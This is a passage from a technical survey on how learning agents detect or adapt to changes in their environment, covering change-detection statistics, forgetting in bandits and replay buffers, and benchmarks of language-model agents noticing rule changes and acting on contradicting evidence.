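for every rule about when to stop, as long as nothing has changed. If the agent stops when M reaches 1,000, the average of M at that moment is at least 1,000, so the average time to a false alarm must be at least 1,000 steps too.

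Suppose the robot's errors x lie between 0 and 1, and under normal conditions the expected next error is never above 0.1, whatever has just happened. The number L = 1 + 2(x − 0.1) then averages at most 1, and the robot can use a version of the Shiryaev-Roberts formula:

Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1).

If normal errors are around 0.05, M settles near 9. If the errors then rise to 0.5, M passes 1,000 on the eighth step of the rise. The guarantee holds even if the errors are skewed or correlated.

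But the limit on the expected error must hold everywhere the robot normally goes. If the expected error in the bumpy aisle is 0.3, the designer has to raise the limit to 0.3. With the same bet size, the rise to 0.5 then takes 17 steps to detect, and a rise from 0.05 to 0.25 on a smooth floor will never trigger an alarm. The designer doesn't have to model the errors, but the method misses some real changes.

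Shin and colleagues applied their method to the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They assumed only that the margin never exceeded 80 points and that it averaged at most −1 before any improvement. The detector was guaranteed to run for at least 1,000 games on average before a false alarm. It found an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

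*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out that a long average wait before a false alarm still permits many early ones. For example, a detector that goes off at step 1 half the time and at step 1,999 otherwise has an average wait of 1,000 steps. Shin and colleagues' method can instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but then the detection delay usually grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

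### Repairs and the delays they add

An agent that works in episodes can treat each episode as one observation. The errors within an episode can then be correlated in any way, as long as the episodes are exchangeable. If the robot calculates a score only at the end of each 1,000-step episode, a martingale that needs 12 large scores to raise an alarm will take about 12,000 steps.

Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid most of this delay. They studied trained agents, including a simulated runner whose rewards stayed correlated for hundreds of steps. They joined randomly chosen episodes from normal operation into long sequences, ran their detector on each one, and picked the threshold at which it raised an alarm in 5% of them. Keeping each episode whole preserved the correlations within it. In new runs without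 a change, the false-alarm rates were close to 5%. The detector also checked the runner 40 times per episode, so it could raise an alarm before the episode ended. But the method assumes a fixed policy, so an agent that keeps learning would need new recordings.

Another option is to record the highest score in each normal run and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of these maxima exceed it. The alarm can then go off in the middle of a run. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. With the threshold set to pass 85% of normal runs, thresholding the world model's prediction error correctly classified 88% of normal runs and 88% of failures. Using the model's uncertainty instead correctly classified 95% of failures.

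Only seven normal runs were available for setting the threshold and seven for testing it. Even a threshold at the highest recorded score then guarantees only that at most one normal run in eight will cause a false alarm. The sample was also too small for the threshold to be reliable. With random scores, about 85% of normal runs should have passed without an alarm, but only 55% did on average, and the results varied widely between splits of the data.

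A single threshold also has to be high enough for the hardest part of the task, such as fetching the ball in Domberg and Schildbach's robot-arm experiment. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) varies the threshold over the episode. This could catch a fault while the arm is only holding the ball, if the arm fetches and holds the ball at about the same times in every episode.

An agent whose experience isn't divided into episodes can leave gaps between the scores it uses. When Han and colleagues used only every 96th score, their detector found an added change in 43 of 45 runs, with a median delay of 405 or 501 steps depending on how soon the forecaster received feedback. It still raised false alarms in 8 of 45 runs without the change.

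The agent can also predict each error from the previous one and monitor only the remainder. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) recommends this when successive errors are strongly correlated. But if the errors rise and stay high, the agent soon predicts most of the rise from the previous error, leaving little to detect. With a correlation of 0.9 between successive errors, a change that would take 18 steps to detect in independent data takes about 340. Most of this delay is unavoidable, because strongly correlated errors contain much less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

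Weighting added at most a few steps in Prinster and colleagues' experiments. It can account for the robot's new route through the bumpy aisle, but the errors there will still come in runs, so the robot would also need one of the other repairs.

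## Is it better to detect a change or simply to keep adapting?

An agent can also adapt without an alarm by giving observations less weight as they age. After a change, the influence of the old observations fades even if the agent never detects the change. Researchers call this passive adaptation, and they call relearning after an alarm active adaptation.

### Constant forgetting

The simplest passive method is a constant learning rate. After each observation, the agent sets

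new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × observation.

When α is 0.05, the latest observation has a weight of 5%, the one 20 steps earlier 1.8%, and the one 100 steps earlier 0.03%. An ordinary average follows the same formula with α equal to 1/n at the nth observation, so later observations barely change it.

Discounting has nearly the same effect. At each step, it multiplies the weight of every past observation by a factor γ slightly below 1. A sliding window instead gives the last τ observations equal weight and ignores the rest.

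Suppose a lever pays out 90% of the time, but after an agent has pulled it 1,000 times, it breaks and never pays again.

| Data used | Typical error before the lever breaks | Failures until the estimate falls below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Last 20 pulls | 6.7 points | 9 |
| Last 200 pulls | 2.1 points | 89 |
| All pulls | 0.9 points | about 800 |

The 20-pull window adapts quickly, but its estimate never gets more precise. If a second lever pays out 85% of the time and the agent keeps the last 20 pulls of each, the worse lever will have the better record about 23% of the time, however long the agent plays. A CUSUM detector designed to catch a dead lever raises an alarm after four failures in a row, and between alarms the agent can average over every pull since the last alarm. When the change is this abrupt and this large, the detector is faster and more precise than the window.

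The window works better when change is gradual. If the lever wears out and its payout rate falls by one percentage point every ten pulls, a 20-pull window lags about one point behind the true rate, with a typical random error of ten points. A 200-pull window has a random error of only three points but lags by ten. The best compromise is about 75 pulls, and the agent doesn't need to identify when the wear began.

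Constant forgetting can help even when the environment doesn't change. Sutton, Koop and Silver found in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* that an agent can do better by continuing to track the best current answer than by settling on a final one, both in a simple example and in the game of Go.

### Forgetting in bandits

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, worked out what forgetting costs in a bandit. Their sliding-window UCB pulls the arm with the highest value of

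average reward in the last τ rounds + B√(ξ ln τ / N),

where N is the number of times the agent pulled that arm in those rounds, B is the largest possible reward and ξ is a constant above 1/2. They also analysed an earlier algorithm, discounted UCB, which uses

Σ γ^(t−s) Xₛ / N + 2B√(ξ ln n / N).

Here t is the current round, and the sum covers every round s in which the agent pulled the arm and got reward Xₛ. N is the sum of the weights γ^(t−s) over the same rounds, and n is the total of N over all arms.

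In both formulas, N shrinks while the agent ignores an arm, so the bonus grows until the agent tries that arm again. Forgetting therefore makes the agent explore without the separate exploration schedule that a change-detecting bandit usually needs.

With M changes in T rounds, sliding-window UCB pulls a given arm while it is not the best at most

C × (T ln τ)/τ + τM + ln² τ

times on average. The first term is the cost of a short memory, because the agent keeps having to check again that a poor arm is poor. The second is the cost of a long one, because after each change the window holds outdated rewards for up to τ rounds. C is a little more than 4B²ξ/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap between this arm and the best one.

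Setting the window length τ to 2B√(T ln T / M) roughly balances the two sources of regret, and total regret then grows as √(MT ln T). For T = 100,000 rounds, M = 10 changes and rewards between 0 and B = 1, the window is about 680 rounds. The corresponding discount factor is 0.9975. Regret under discounting grows slightly faster, as √(MT) ln T. Ordinary UCB does far worse in some changing bandits, where its regret grows at least as fast as T/ln T.

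So forgetting, like detection, achieves nearly the best possible growth rate. But the agent must know T and M to choose the window, whereas DAL, for example, doesn't need to know them. The bound is also loose. In the same example, the bound exceeds the number of rounds if the gap is only 0.1.

In Garivier and Moulines's first simulation, one arm gave a reward 50% of the time throughout, while another rose from 40% to 90% at round 3,000 and fell back at round 5,000. Ordinary UCB responded quickly to the rise because it had tried that arm so little that its estimate was still uncertain. It responded slowly to the fall because, after 2,000 pulls at 90%, an average needs 8,000 more at 40% to come down to 50%. Both forgetting algorithms returned to the right arm much sooner. They also kept up in a second simulation, where one arm's reward rate rose and fell smoothly. Garivier and Moulines set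 the window and discount using the true horizon and number of changes, and they didn't test a change detector.

Practical systems use the idea too. The game-playing agent in *Agent57* (2020) includes a simplified sliding-window UCB.

### Old data in a deep agent

A deep learning agent usually stores past transitions in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Long after a change, most of its training data may still reflect the old rules, so continuing to train doesn't by itself make the agent forget them.

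Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, describe a dilemma in choosing the size of a replay buffer. In a large buffer, outdated data interfere with new data. A small buffer discards outdated data sooner, but it also discards correct data about places the agent hasn't visited lately, and the network then forgets those places.

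In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang uses an alarm to decide when to empty the buffer. The agent is DreamerV3, controlling a simulated two-legged walker. Every 100 frames (simulator steps), the detector reads the world model's dynamics loss and expresses it as z, the number of standard deviations above the average of the last 100 readings, leaving out the most recent few. It then updates

S = max(0, S + z − 0.5)

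and raises an alarm when S exceeds 8. If the loss jumps by three standard deviations and stays there, the alarm comes at the fourth reading, or after 400 frames. The moving average keeps ordinary learning from setting off the alarm.

When Yang doubled gravity, the detector raised an alarm 200 to 1,000 frames later in each of three runs, with no earlier false alarm. That is quick, but the runs provide little evidence about how often it raises false alarms. If they followed the main experiment's schedule, each had 40,000 frames before the change, some of them in the detector's warm-up. A detector that averages one false alarm every 50,000 frames would still raise none before the change in any of the three runs about one time in eight.

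Yang compared three responses to a change. A passive agent kept its whole buffer and went on training. A second agent reset the parts of its world model that predict what happens next, keeping its policy and the network that reads observations. This imitates what MBCD does when it creates a model for a new context. The third agent kept its model and cut its buffer from about 150,000 transitions to the newest 10,000, so that new experience soon replaced everything from before the change. These are the average returns (total reward per episode):

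| Change | Frames after the change | Keep everything | Reset the model | Discard old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | First 30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled | Next 60,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motor strength halved | First 30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Motor strength halved | Next 60,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

The passive agent never recovered. Resetting the model eventually worked, but performance first collapsed while the agent relearned from scratch. Discarding the data avoided most of that collapse, probably because the way observations relate to states hadn't changed. The differences between the two active responses in the later frames are within the variation between runs.

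Yang also reports a case in which discarding old data hurt performance. When gravity rose by only half, the passive agent recovered to about 900, roughly its level before the change, while the agent that discarded its old data levelled off near 716. Much of the discarded data was still valid.

The study covers one task, and its three runs per condition all start from the same trained agent, so they understate how much results might vary. For the returns in the table, Yang triggered the response at the known time of the change. Yang let the detector trigger the response only in a test with doubled gravity, where discarding still beat the passive agent by 203 points over the later frames.

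### When old data are worth keeping

A related study by Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explains the result for milder gravity. Old data add bias, because they describe different rules, but they reduce random error, because there are more of them. For an agent estimating a simple average, keeping only the newest w of N observations pays off if the change is larger than

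σ√[(1/w − 1/N) / (ρ² − ρ_w²)],

where σ is the noise in one observation, ρ is the outdated share of all the data and ρ_w is the outdated share of the newest w. Suppose the warehouse robot has timed 1,000 trips, the last 100 of them on a polished floor. It should discard the first 900 if the polish changed the average by more than about 0.1 standard deviations. A neural world model has far more to learn than one average, so its threshold is probably much higher.

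In tests on the walker, one agent used a permanent sliding window, always training on its newest 10,000 transitions. Another trained on all its transitions. A third used a buffer, based on an earlier method called WMAR, that also keeps a varied sample of older experience.

| Change | Keep everything | Newest 10,000 only | Varied sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor strength halved for good | 177 | 323 | 387 |
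| One motor dead for good | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Motor strength alternating every 20,000 frames | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

The window helped after a large, lasting change, but it lost about 200 points both when the old rules kept returning and when nothing changed. The size of the change also mattered, as the formula suggests. In runs from separately trained agents, the window lost 154 points when motor strength fell to 60% and gained 68 when it fell to 50%.

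Those runs also compare constant forgetting with a single reset most directly. After motor strength halved, an agent that cleared its buffer once, at the change, averaged 425, compared with 288 for the sliding window and 220 for the full buffer. This favours detection, although the researchers again supplied the time of the change. When the old strength kept returning, the single reset averaged 312, far below the full buffer's 487.

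After detecting a change, an agent must still decide which data to discard. Yang and colleagues wrote a rule to choose between the full buffer and the window. It used the estimated size of the change and how well the age of the data separated outdated from current transitions. In recordings of five runs where motor strength was halved, their detector found every change one episode after it happened, but the rule picked the better buffer in only three runs. Over all 24 recordings, the rule was right in 19, but it used each complete recording to make its choice, and the researchers had set its thresholds on the same walker.

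The window's harm also carried over to TD-MPC2, another world-model algorithm, but its benefit did not clearly do so. With the window, TD-MPC2 scored only 8 points higher after a motor failed, which is within the margin of error, and 123 points lower when the old rules returned.

### Forgetting selectively

An agent can also forget old data in some places and keep it in others, without having to detect a change. The method of Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues removes the oldest transition from a similar state whenever a new transition arrives and the buffer already holds enough similar ones. If the reward at one loading dock changes, records from the robot's new visits replace its old records of that dock, while its records of the other aisles stay. The method helped several world-model agents, including DreamerV2, adapt substantially better to local reward changes. It can't help if the rules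 have also changed in an aisle the robot no longer visits.

Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-sampled Value Decay*, make the opposite choice for machines that wear out gradually. Their agent learns a value for each action in each state, and during training it also picks states at random and sets

value = (1 − η) × value + η × baseline.

With η at 0.01, 100 such updates remove 63% of the difference from the baseline. Visits to a state restore its value, so only the values of states the agent no longer visits fade. Decay improved on the same algorithms without it in all six changing environments and had the best average rank, although the lead in rank was not statistically significant. PPO, which trains only on fresh experience and so stores no outdated transitions, had the highest return in three environments but failed to learn in a fourth. The researchers did not compare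 any of these methods with a change detector.

### ε-WM

A world model can also adapt without retraining at all. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ε-WM*, built one that corrects itself after every prediction error. It has three predictors with fixed weights, and it adjusts their output in three ways:

- *A fast correction* for each predictor responds at once to an error. The numbers behind it shrink by 20% at every step, so half of the response is gone after about three steps.
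- *A slow correction* has no built-in decay and builds up while errors persist. Each error moves it by an amount that rises with the model's uncertainty and falls with the estimated noise, much as in a Kalman filter.
- *A set of weights* shifts towards whichever predictors have recently been most accurate.

If something bumps a robot arm, the fast correction should absorb the error and then fade. If the arm picks up a heavy load, the errors continue and the slow correction takes over. When the model predicts 40 steps ahead without new observations, the slow correction and the weights stay fixed, so the prediction doesn't drift back to the old dynamics.

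ε-WM uses no explicit alarm. It never tests whether a change has occurred, and no threshold triggers a switch or a reset. It does cap very large errors before they reach the fast correction and the weights, but this only limits how far one observation can move them. It also clears its corrections before each prediction and rebuilds them from the last 64 steps, or 3.2 seconds. In effect it is a sliding window that has learned how to interpret its contents.

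On five simulated data sets covering four robots, ε-WM's average error was 16% to 34% lower than that of the strongest of ten other models. Its error fell by 59% within four steps of a lasting change, compared with 49% for the strongest other models. On three of the robots, the numbers behind the slow correction moved 1.4 to 1.9 times as far just after a lasting change as just before it, but they moved no farther after a brief disturbance. In a control task where a running robot's joints failed one after another, ε-WM earned an average return of 93.1, 13.8 more than the second-best model.

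MBCD was among the ten models, and ε-WM was more accurate in every run. This is weak evidence against detection in general. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy at predicting 40 steps ahead, which they had trained ε-WM to do, but they trained MBCD to predict only one step ahead. They also trained ε-WM on many examples of changing dynamics. It stayed ahead when changes went beyond the training range, but by as little as 6%. If its corrections can't represent a certain kind of change, its fixed predictors would need retraining, and ε-WM has no signal to trigger that.

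### When an alarm is worth having

Surveys of learning from changing data mostly agree on a rule of thumb. *Spiking Neural Networks and Online Learning* (2019) recommends passive methods for gradual drift and recurring conditions, and active ones for abrupt change. *Continual Learning for Predictive Maintenance* (2023) explains that passive methods usually adapt too slowly after an abrupt change. The walker experiments support this with one qualification, which is that two passive agents get opposite results when old rules return if one keeps everything and the other keeps a short window.

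The better choice also depends on how often changes happen. If they are rare, an alarm is better, because a short window keeps discarding data that is still useful. An alarm doesn't help if changes come faster than the detector can respond. Detecting a lever's drop from 90% to 70% takes about 60 pulls at one false alarm per 10,000 pulls, so an agent whose levers change every 50 pulls would do better to forget continuously.

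A needless reset can also hurt performance. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) identifies false alarms as the main problem with active adaptation. Yang's results give a rough idea of how much a reset can help or hurt, since discarding old data gained about 203 points after gravity doubled but lost about 184 after it rose by half. If an agent couldn't tell these two changes apart, resetting at every alarm would break even when about 48% of the alarms came from the larger change.

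The agent can improve those odds by making its response reversible. After an alarm, it can stop training on old transitions but keep a copy instead of deleting them. If its predictions don't improve, or the old rules return, it can resume training on them. This takes some storage, and the agent performs worse for a while.

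## Do language-model agents notice when an environment's rules change?

Language-model agents, like ε-WM, have to adapt with fixed weights. Such an agent is a program that lets a large language model choose its actions. At each step, the program gives the model a text, called the context, containing the task, the actions so far and the environment's responses. The model writes the next action, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the context. Anything the agent learns during the task has to be in the context or in notes that it saves and rereads.

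Most agents in the earlier sections predict a next state or a reward and then measure the error. A language-model agent usually chooses an action directly from its context. It may act as if a door will open without giving a probability that a detector could score.

A language model calculates probabilities for each next piece of text, so a designer could measure the Shannon surprise of each response from the environment as the model reads it. But this score would depend on phrasing as well as events. "The door stays shut" and "the door does not open" would probably get different scores, even though they describe the same failure.

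### Agents facing an unannounced change

*EvoBelief* (October 2026) tested agents in a game with keys and doors where a hidden rule changes without notice partway through a series of episodes. One agent writes down rules that observations can refute, and replaces the ones that are refuted. A comparison agent never revises its world model.

In one version of the game, the agent with written rules did no worse than the agent with the frozen model before the switch. The two performed equally well in the first episodes after the switch, and the lead of the agent with written rules was largest in the later episodes, after it had adopted a new rule. In the runs used for development, it ended at or above its earlier level of success. It made 98 model calls per episode, compared with 178 for the agent with the frozen model, which used all 24 of its permitted decisions in every episode.

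An agent can therefore recover from a silent change, but this one took several episodes to pull ahead. The comparison is less informative about ordinary language-model agents, which keep their history and could work out the new rule from it.

A language model also brings expectations from its training. In the same study, an agent that relied on such expectations played competently where the game mostly matched them but failed where one hidden rule contradicted them.

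Other recent benchmarks test whether agents can learn fixed hidden rules, which they must do before they can detect a change in the rules. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used grid puzzles and found that frontier models such as Opus-5 still have major difficulty working out the rules. In the text games of *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), the best human players scored higher than the best agent and recovered from setbacks more often. Agents could also learn more slowly when characters, objects or layouts changed between episodes, even though the rules stayed the same. An agent in this situation must avoid mistaking a new layout for new rules.

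### AutumnBench

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) includes a test specifically for detecting changes. In WorldTest, the paper's general method, an agent explores an environment without rewards and then gets a task in a modified version of it. AutumnBench applies this method to 43 small grid worlds, including simple games and simulations of processes such as plant growth. Each world has three tasks: predicting a hidden part of the grid, reaching a goal and detecting a change.

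The change-detection task works as follows:

1. The agent learns that it will later have to find a change in one of the world's rules.
2. It explores the original world for as long as it likes. It can press arrow keys, click on cells, wait, or reset the world to its starting state.
3. It enters a version of the world that behaves normally at first. At some point, a rule changes.
4. When it thinks this has happened, it declares a change and picks the step where the change occurred.

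The agents know that a change is coming, so the task doesn't test whether they would notice one unprompted. That may be harder, as Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts found it was for people.

The correct answer, t\*, is the first step at which the agent sees something impossible under the original rules. Suppose clicking on a cell always turned it blue before the change and turns it red afterward. Then t\* is the step at which the agent first sees a cell turn red. Some of the worlds are partly random, but an agent that knows the original rules perfectly can still avoid false alarms by waiting for an impossible observation, which proves that something has changed.

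However, the agent may have to trigger the change by reaching a particular state or taking a particular action. A player that acted at random for 1,000 steps almost always triggered it in 24 of the worlds and never in two.

An answer gets the full score of 1 if it names t\* or the step just before it, and zero if it names any earlier step. A later answer t gets

1.377 / (1 − x e^(−x)) − 1.178, where x = t/t\*.

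If the change came at step 20, naming step 40 scores 0.71 and naming step 60 scores 0.44.

| Player | Change detection | All three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 22.2% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3% | 19.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.8% | 39.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6% | 19.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 9.5% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 7.7% | 15.7% |
| People | 97% or more in most worlds | 90.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 is from 2026 and the other models are from 2025, so none is close to the best models now available. Opus 4.6 did no better than o3 at detecting changes, but it was well ahead of the older models on the other two tasks, scoring 44.2% on hidden parts of the grid and 55.8% on reaching goals.

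### What the low scores mean

The published formula gives a late answer at least about 0.2, however late it is, so a score of zero means the agent answered too early or gave no valid answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 11.6% consists of five full scores and 38 zeros, so its problem wasn't slow detection.

An agent that hasn't learned the original rules well is likely to raise false alarms. If it never saw two objects collide while exploring, it may mistake a normal collision for a rule change. A neural world model has the same weakness in states the agent has rarely visited.

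A player can also score surprisingly well under this formula just by taking many steps. After 1,000 random steps, it has triggered the change about 80% of the time, averaged over the 43 worlds. If it then named the last step, it would score at least 16% on average without understanding anything. Three of the six models scored lower than this, and the best did not score much higher. Those three models didn't necessarily understand less than a random player, since they were trying to name the right step, but small differences between the models' scores clearly don't measure understanding.

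Chance also affects the scores, because each model had only one run per problem. With 43 problems, it typically shifts a score of 20% by up to six points. The top three models are therefore effectively tied.

For the human figure, Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people, collected 20 attempts at each problem, and took the 80th-percentile score, so it doesn't represent a typical person's performance. If five of the 20 attempts at a problem were perfect, the human score is perfect even if the other 15 people failed. The researchers chose this measure because effort varies widely among people recruited online. It shows what an attentive person can do, but a fairer comparison would also give each model 20 attempts and take its 80th-percentile score.

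People watched a coloured grid animated at three to eight frames per second, while the models read lists of colour names with no time limit. Some of the gap between them may come from the difficulty of following moving objects in text.

Stronger models may not be better at detecting changes. Warrier and colleagues compared the models' results with their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software. The rank correlation was 0.99 for predicting hidden parts of the grid, 0.90 for reaching goals, and 0.26 for detecting changes. They suggest that detecting a change requires an agent to work out what would have happened under the old rules, a skill that existing benchmarks don't directly test. With six models and so many zero scores, the low correlation could also be due to chance.

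### Resets and contradictory evidence

People used resets more often than the models did. After a reset, people tended to repeat their previous actions with a small change, which isolates the effect of one action. Warrier and colleagues measured this by comparing the actions before and after each reset and finding the longest series that appears in the same order in both. If a player does "left, left, click, up", resets, and then does "left, left, click, down", three of four actions match, for a score of 0.75. People averaged 0.64, and the models ranged from 0.19 for o3 to 0.36 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

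This is good experimental practice, but it doesn't explain the differences among the models. Of the five models in this analysis, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated themselves least after resets and had the highest change-detection scores.

Warrier and colleagues also report that models often keep using the rules they learned while exploring, even after recognising that new observations contradict them. They saw this especially in the task of predicting hidden parts of the grid. Their evidence comes from reading the models' reasoning, and they don't say how often this happened. In that task the rules haven't changed, so a contradiction means the model had the rules wrong from the start.

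The example notes from Claude 4 Sonnet show a more complicated failure. While exploring, the model concluded that the left arrow moved a blue cell right, that the other arrows moved it left, and that clicks did nothing. In the test, the cell moved up and down with no key pressed. The model wrote that this differed from what it had seen before, and tried one new pattern after another. It finally chose an answer by assuming that clicks create blue cells, which contradicted its earlier conclusion. The model noticed that its old rules no longer fit and dropped them, but it didn't find the right ones.

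The model might have avoided the original mistake by using the waiting action to see what moved on its own. The blue cell's world keeps moving when the player does nothing, so without waiting, the model couldn't tell which movements its key presses had caused. Its exploration notes record no use of that action.

### Do these agents have a predictor?

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that current language-model agents lack a model of the environment that they update during a task, which curious agents need. During a task, the language model is a fixed function that turns a context into probabilities for the next piece of text. Sampling more outputs, searching over several lines of reasoning or looking up documents changes how the agent uses this function or what the agent reads, but they argue that none of these updates such a model.

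They propose that a curious agent should meet four requirements:

1. It predicts how the environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions partly because they should improve its predictions.
4. It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context.

A fifth requirement, choosing what to investigate, applies only to open-ended work such as research.

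Fixed weights alone don't prevent an agent from learning or detecting a change. The lever agent always uses the same formula, but its estimate of the payout rate still falls after each failure. CUSUM is a fixed formula too. The weights only need to compute a function that gives the right answer when the history contains a change.

Amayuelas and colleagues largely accept this point. They agree that learning from the context can meet the first two requirements, but argue that it doesn't meet the other two by itself, because the agent still chooses actions to complete its task and loses what it learned when the context runs out. They also cite an experiment in which agents came across useful information but didn't act on it.

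Their argument is therefore stronger against calling these agents curious than against saying the agents can detect changes. An agent needs the first two requirements to detect a change in what it is already doing. It needs the third when the change affects an option it has stopped trying, and the fourth when the task is longer than its context.

The third requirement also matters when ordinary actions don't reveal the change. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) lets agents design their own probes to discover hidden rules. One kind of rule returns the smallest amount by which any input exceeds its threshold, and another returns the largest. If both inputs exceed their thresholds by 2, both rules return 2, so an agent that repeats this probe can't tell that one rule has replaced the other. A probe with the first input 2 above its threshold and the second 1 below distinguishes them, because the first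 rule returns −1 and the second returns 2.

Experiments are needed to find out whether a model's fixed function handles changes well. Amayuelas and colleagues cite work that describes learning from context as a form of Bayesian inference about which pattern from the training data best explains the text. If that inference allows only one pattern throughout the text, the model will adapt too slowly, like the lever agent that rules out change. But a model trained on texts in which rules switch could learn to give recent evidence more weight.

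On AutumnBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right step in five worlds without any change to its weights, and it is unlikely that all five were luck. But it also scored zero 38 times, so it couldn't do this reliably.

Training can also make the fixed function better at learning. Ning and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on puzzles with hidden rules. Its score on their private test rose from 2.1 to 5.4, and its scores on four outside benchmarks rose by 4.1 points on average. These gains were small, and the puzzles tested whether the model could discover rules, not whether it could detect changes in them. Amayuelas and colleagues object that such training happens between tasks, too early to help an agent revise its predictions during one, but the model may learn in training how to revise them.

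Amayuelas and colleagues suggest ways to test agents without looking inside them. The agent could predict the result of each action before taking it, and the tester could score the prediction. To check whether the agent has learned from its observations, the tester could compare its later predictions with those of an agent that hadn't seen them. A tester could extend this to change detection by secretly altering a rule and counting the failures before the agent's predictions switch.

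### Agents that write down the rules

Some agents make explicit predictions that they can check. WorldLLM, as Amayuelas and colleagues describe it, keeps hypotheses in ordinary language about how its environment responds. It revises them as it observes more, and chooses actions using signals such as how badly its predictions have been failing.

*Schema* (2026) describes an agent that writes its understanding of an environment as a program. The agent can run the program to predict what an action will do, compare the prediction with what happens, and correct the code. It scored 99.2% for action efficiency on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games, while the same language model scored 58.7% in ordinary coding software. The agent also solved all 21 public games in DiG-bench, another benchmark of hidden rules. These results show how much explicit, testable predictions can help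 an agent learn rules, but they don't show how quickly it would detect a rule change.

When a program's prediction fails, the agent has to decide whether the program was always wrong or the rules have changed. If it has stored its history, it can look for a corrected program that reproduces everything it has seen. Finding one suggests the old program was incomplete. If no simple program fits the whole history, but one fits everything before a certain step and another fits everything after it, a change is the better explanation. The GLR test uses the same logic, but with averages instead of programs. The agent has to prefer simple programs because a program with enough special cases can fit any history.

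*EvoBelief* gives an example of a rule that was incomplete from the start. In the fifth episode, the agent's experiment supported the rule that toggling a door opens it while the agent holds the blue key. Later in that episode, an observation refuted the rule, because it ignored the state of the door. (Toggling a door that is already open would presumably close it.) The agent dropped the rule within three decisions. The game's rules had not changed, so signaling a change at the first failed prediction would have been a false alarm.

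The agent normally waits for independent confirmation before it relies on a new rule. When the researchers removed this requirement, the agent did almost as well. They treat this as a null result and point out that actions in the game always have the same effect in the same situation, so a single observation is strong evidence. Relying on a single observation wouldn't work for the warehouse robot, which would discard the useful rule "forward moves me one cell" the first time it slipped. It would have to record a probability instead and use a detector such as CUSUM.

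## Do language-model agents act on feedback that contradicts their expectations?

Suppose a language-model agent orders goods for the warehouse, and a stock tool returns a count of −3 pallets. To benefit from this reply, the agent has to receive it, register that something is wrong, and change its plan. If the program cuts off the reply before it reaches the context, the agent never receives it. If the agent calculates an order from −3 without comment, it hasn't registered the problem. If it writes that the number looks wrong but places the same order anyway, it has registered the problem but not acted on it. A test that records only whether the order was right doesn't show which of these failures occurred.

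In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that contradicted the agents' errors in 95 failed runs, nearly all by teams of agents answering questions. In 68 runs, such evidence appeared in the record before the run failed. The agents never mentioned it in 41 of these, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and acted on it in seven. Even when agents replanned, they typically changed the next action but kept the false belief, much as Warrier and colleagues saw on AutumnBench. The sample excludes runs that succeeded because agents acted on such evidence, so it can't show how often agents respond well. A language model labelled the runs, and people haven't yet checked a sample of its labels.

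### Solutions left in plain sight

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted a complete solution to each task where the agent would probably come across it. They measured separately whether agents saw the solution and whether they acted on it. On two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench (varied command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (faults in real software to repair), they put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. On a third, AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps such as email and calendars, they added a command whose help text says that it returns the complete solution to the task.

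An agent discovered the solution if the file or command appeared in its context. It interacted with the solution if any of its own commands mentioned it, even just to read the file. These are the shares of runs with discovery and with interaction, over ten attempts at each task:

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-120b | GLM-4.7 | Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81%, 37% | 79%, 50% | 80%, 50% |
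| SWE-Bench Verified | 98%, 17% | 53%, 6% | 94%, 15% |
| AppWorld | 98%, 0.5% | 100%, 0.3% | 91%, 6% |

gpt-oss-120b solved far fewer tasks when it ignored the file. It solved 44.5% of Terminal-Bench tasks without the solution in the folder, 55.9% with it there, and 81.7% when the researchers told it to find the file and run it. Whether it used the file also varied between attempts. On 82.5% of the tasks, it interacted with the file in at least one of ten attempts.

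Engländer and colleagues call the missing ability environmental curiosity, meaning that an agent recognises and investigates relevant things it didn't expect to find. They tested four influences on it:

- *Reasoning.* When gpt-oss-120b had discovered the file on Terminal-Bench, it interacted with it 18% of the time with a low reasoning budget and 46% with a high one. On AppWorld, interaction stayed near zero at every budget.
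- *Prompts.* On Terminal-Bench, interaction was 23% with a basic prompt, 29% with an instruction to explore first, and 37% with an instruction to investigate every file. The 37% in the table therefore already includes the strongest of these prompts. A message at the moment of discovery, asking whether anything observed so far might be relevant, raised it to 53%.
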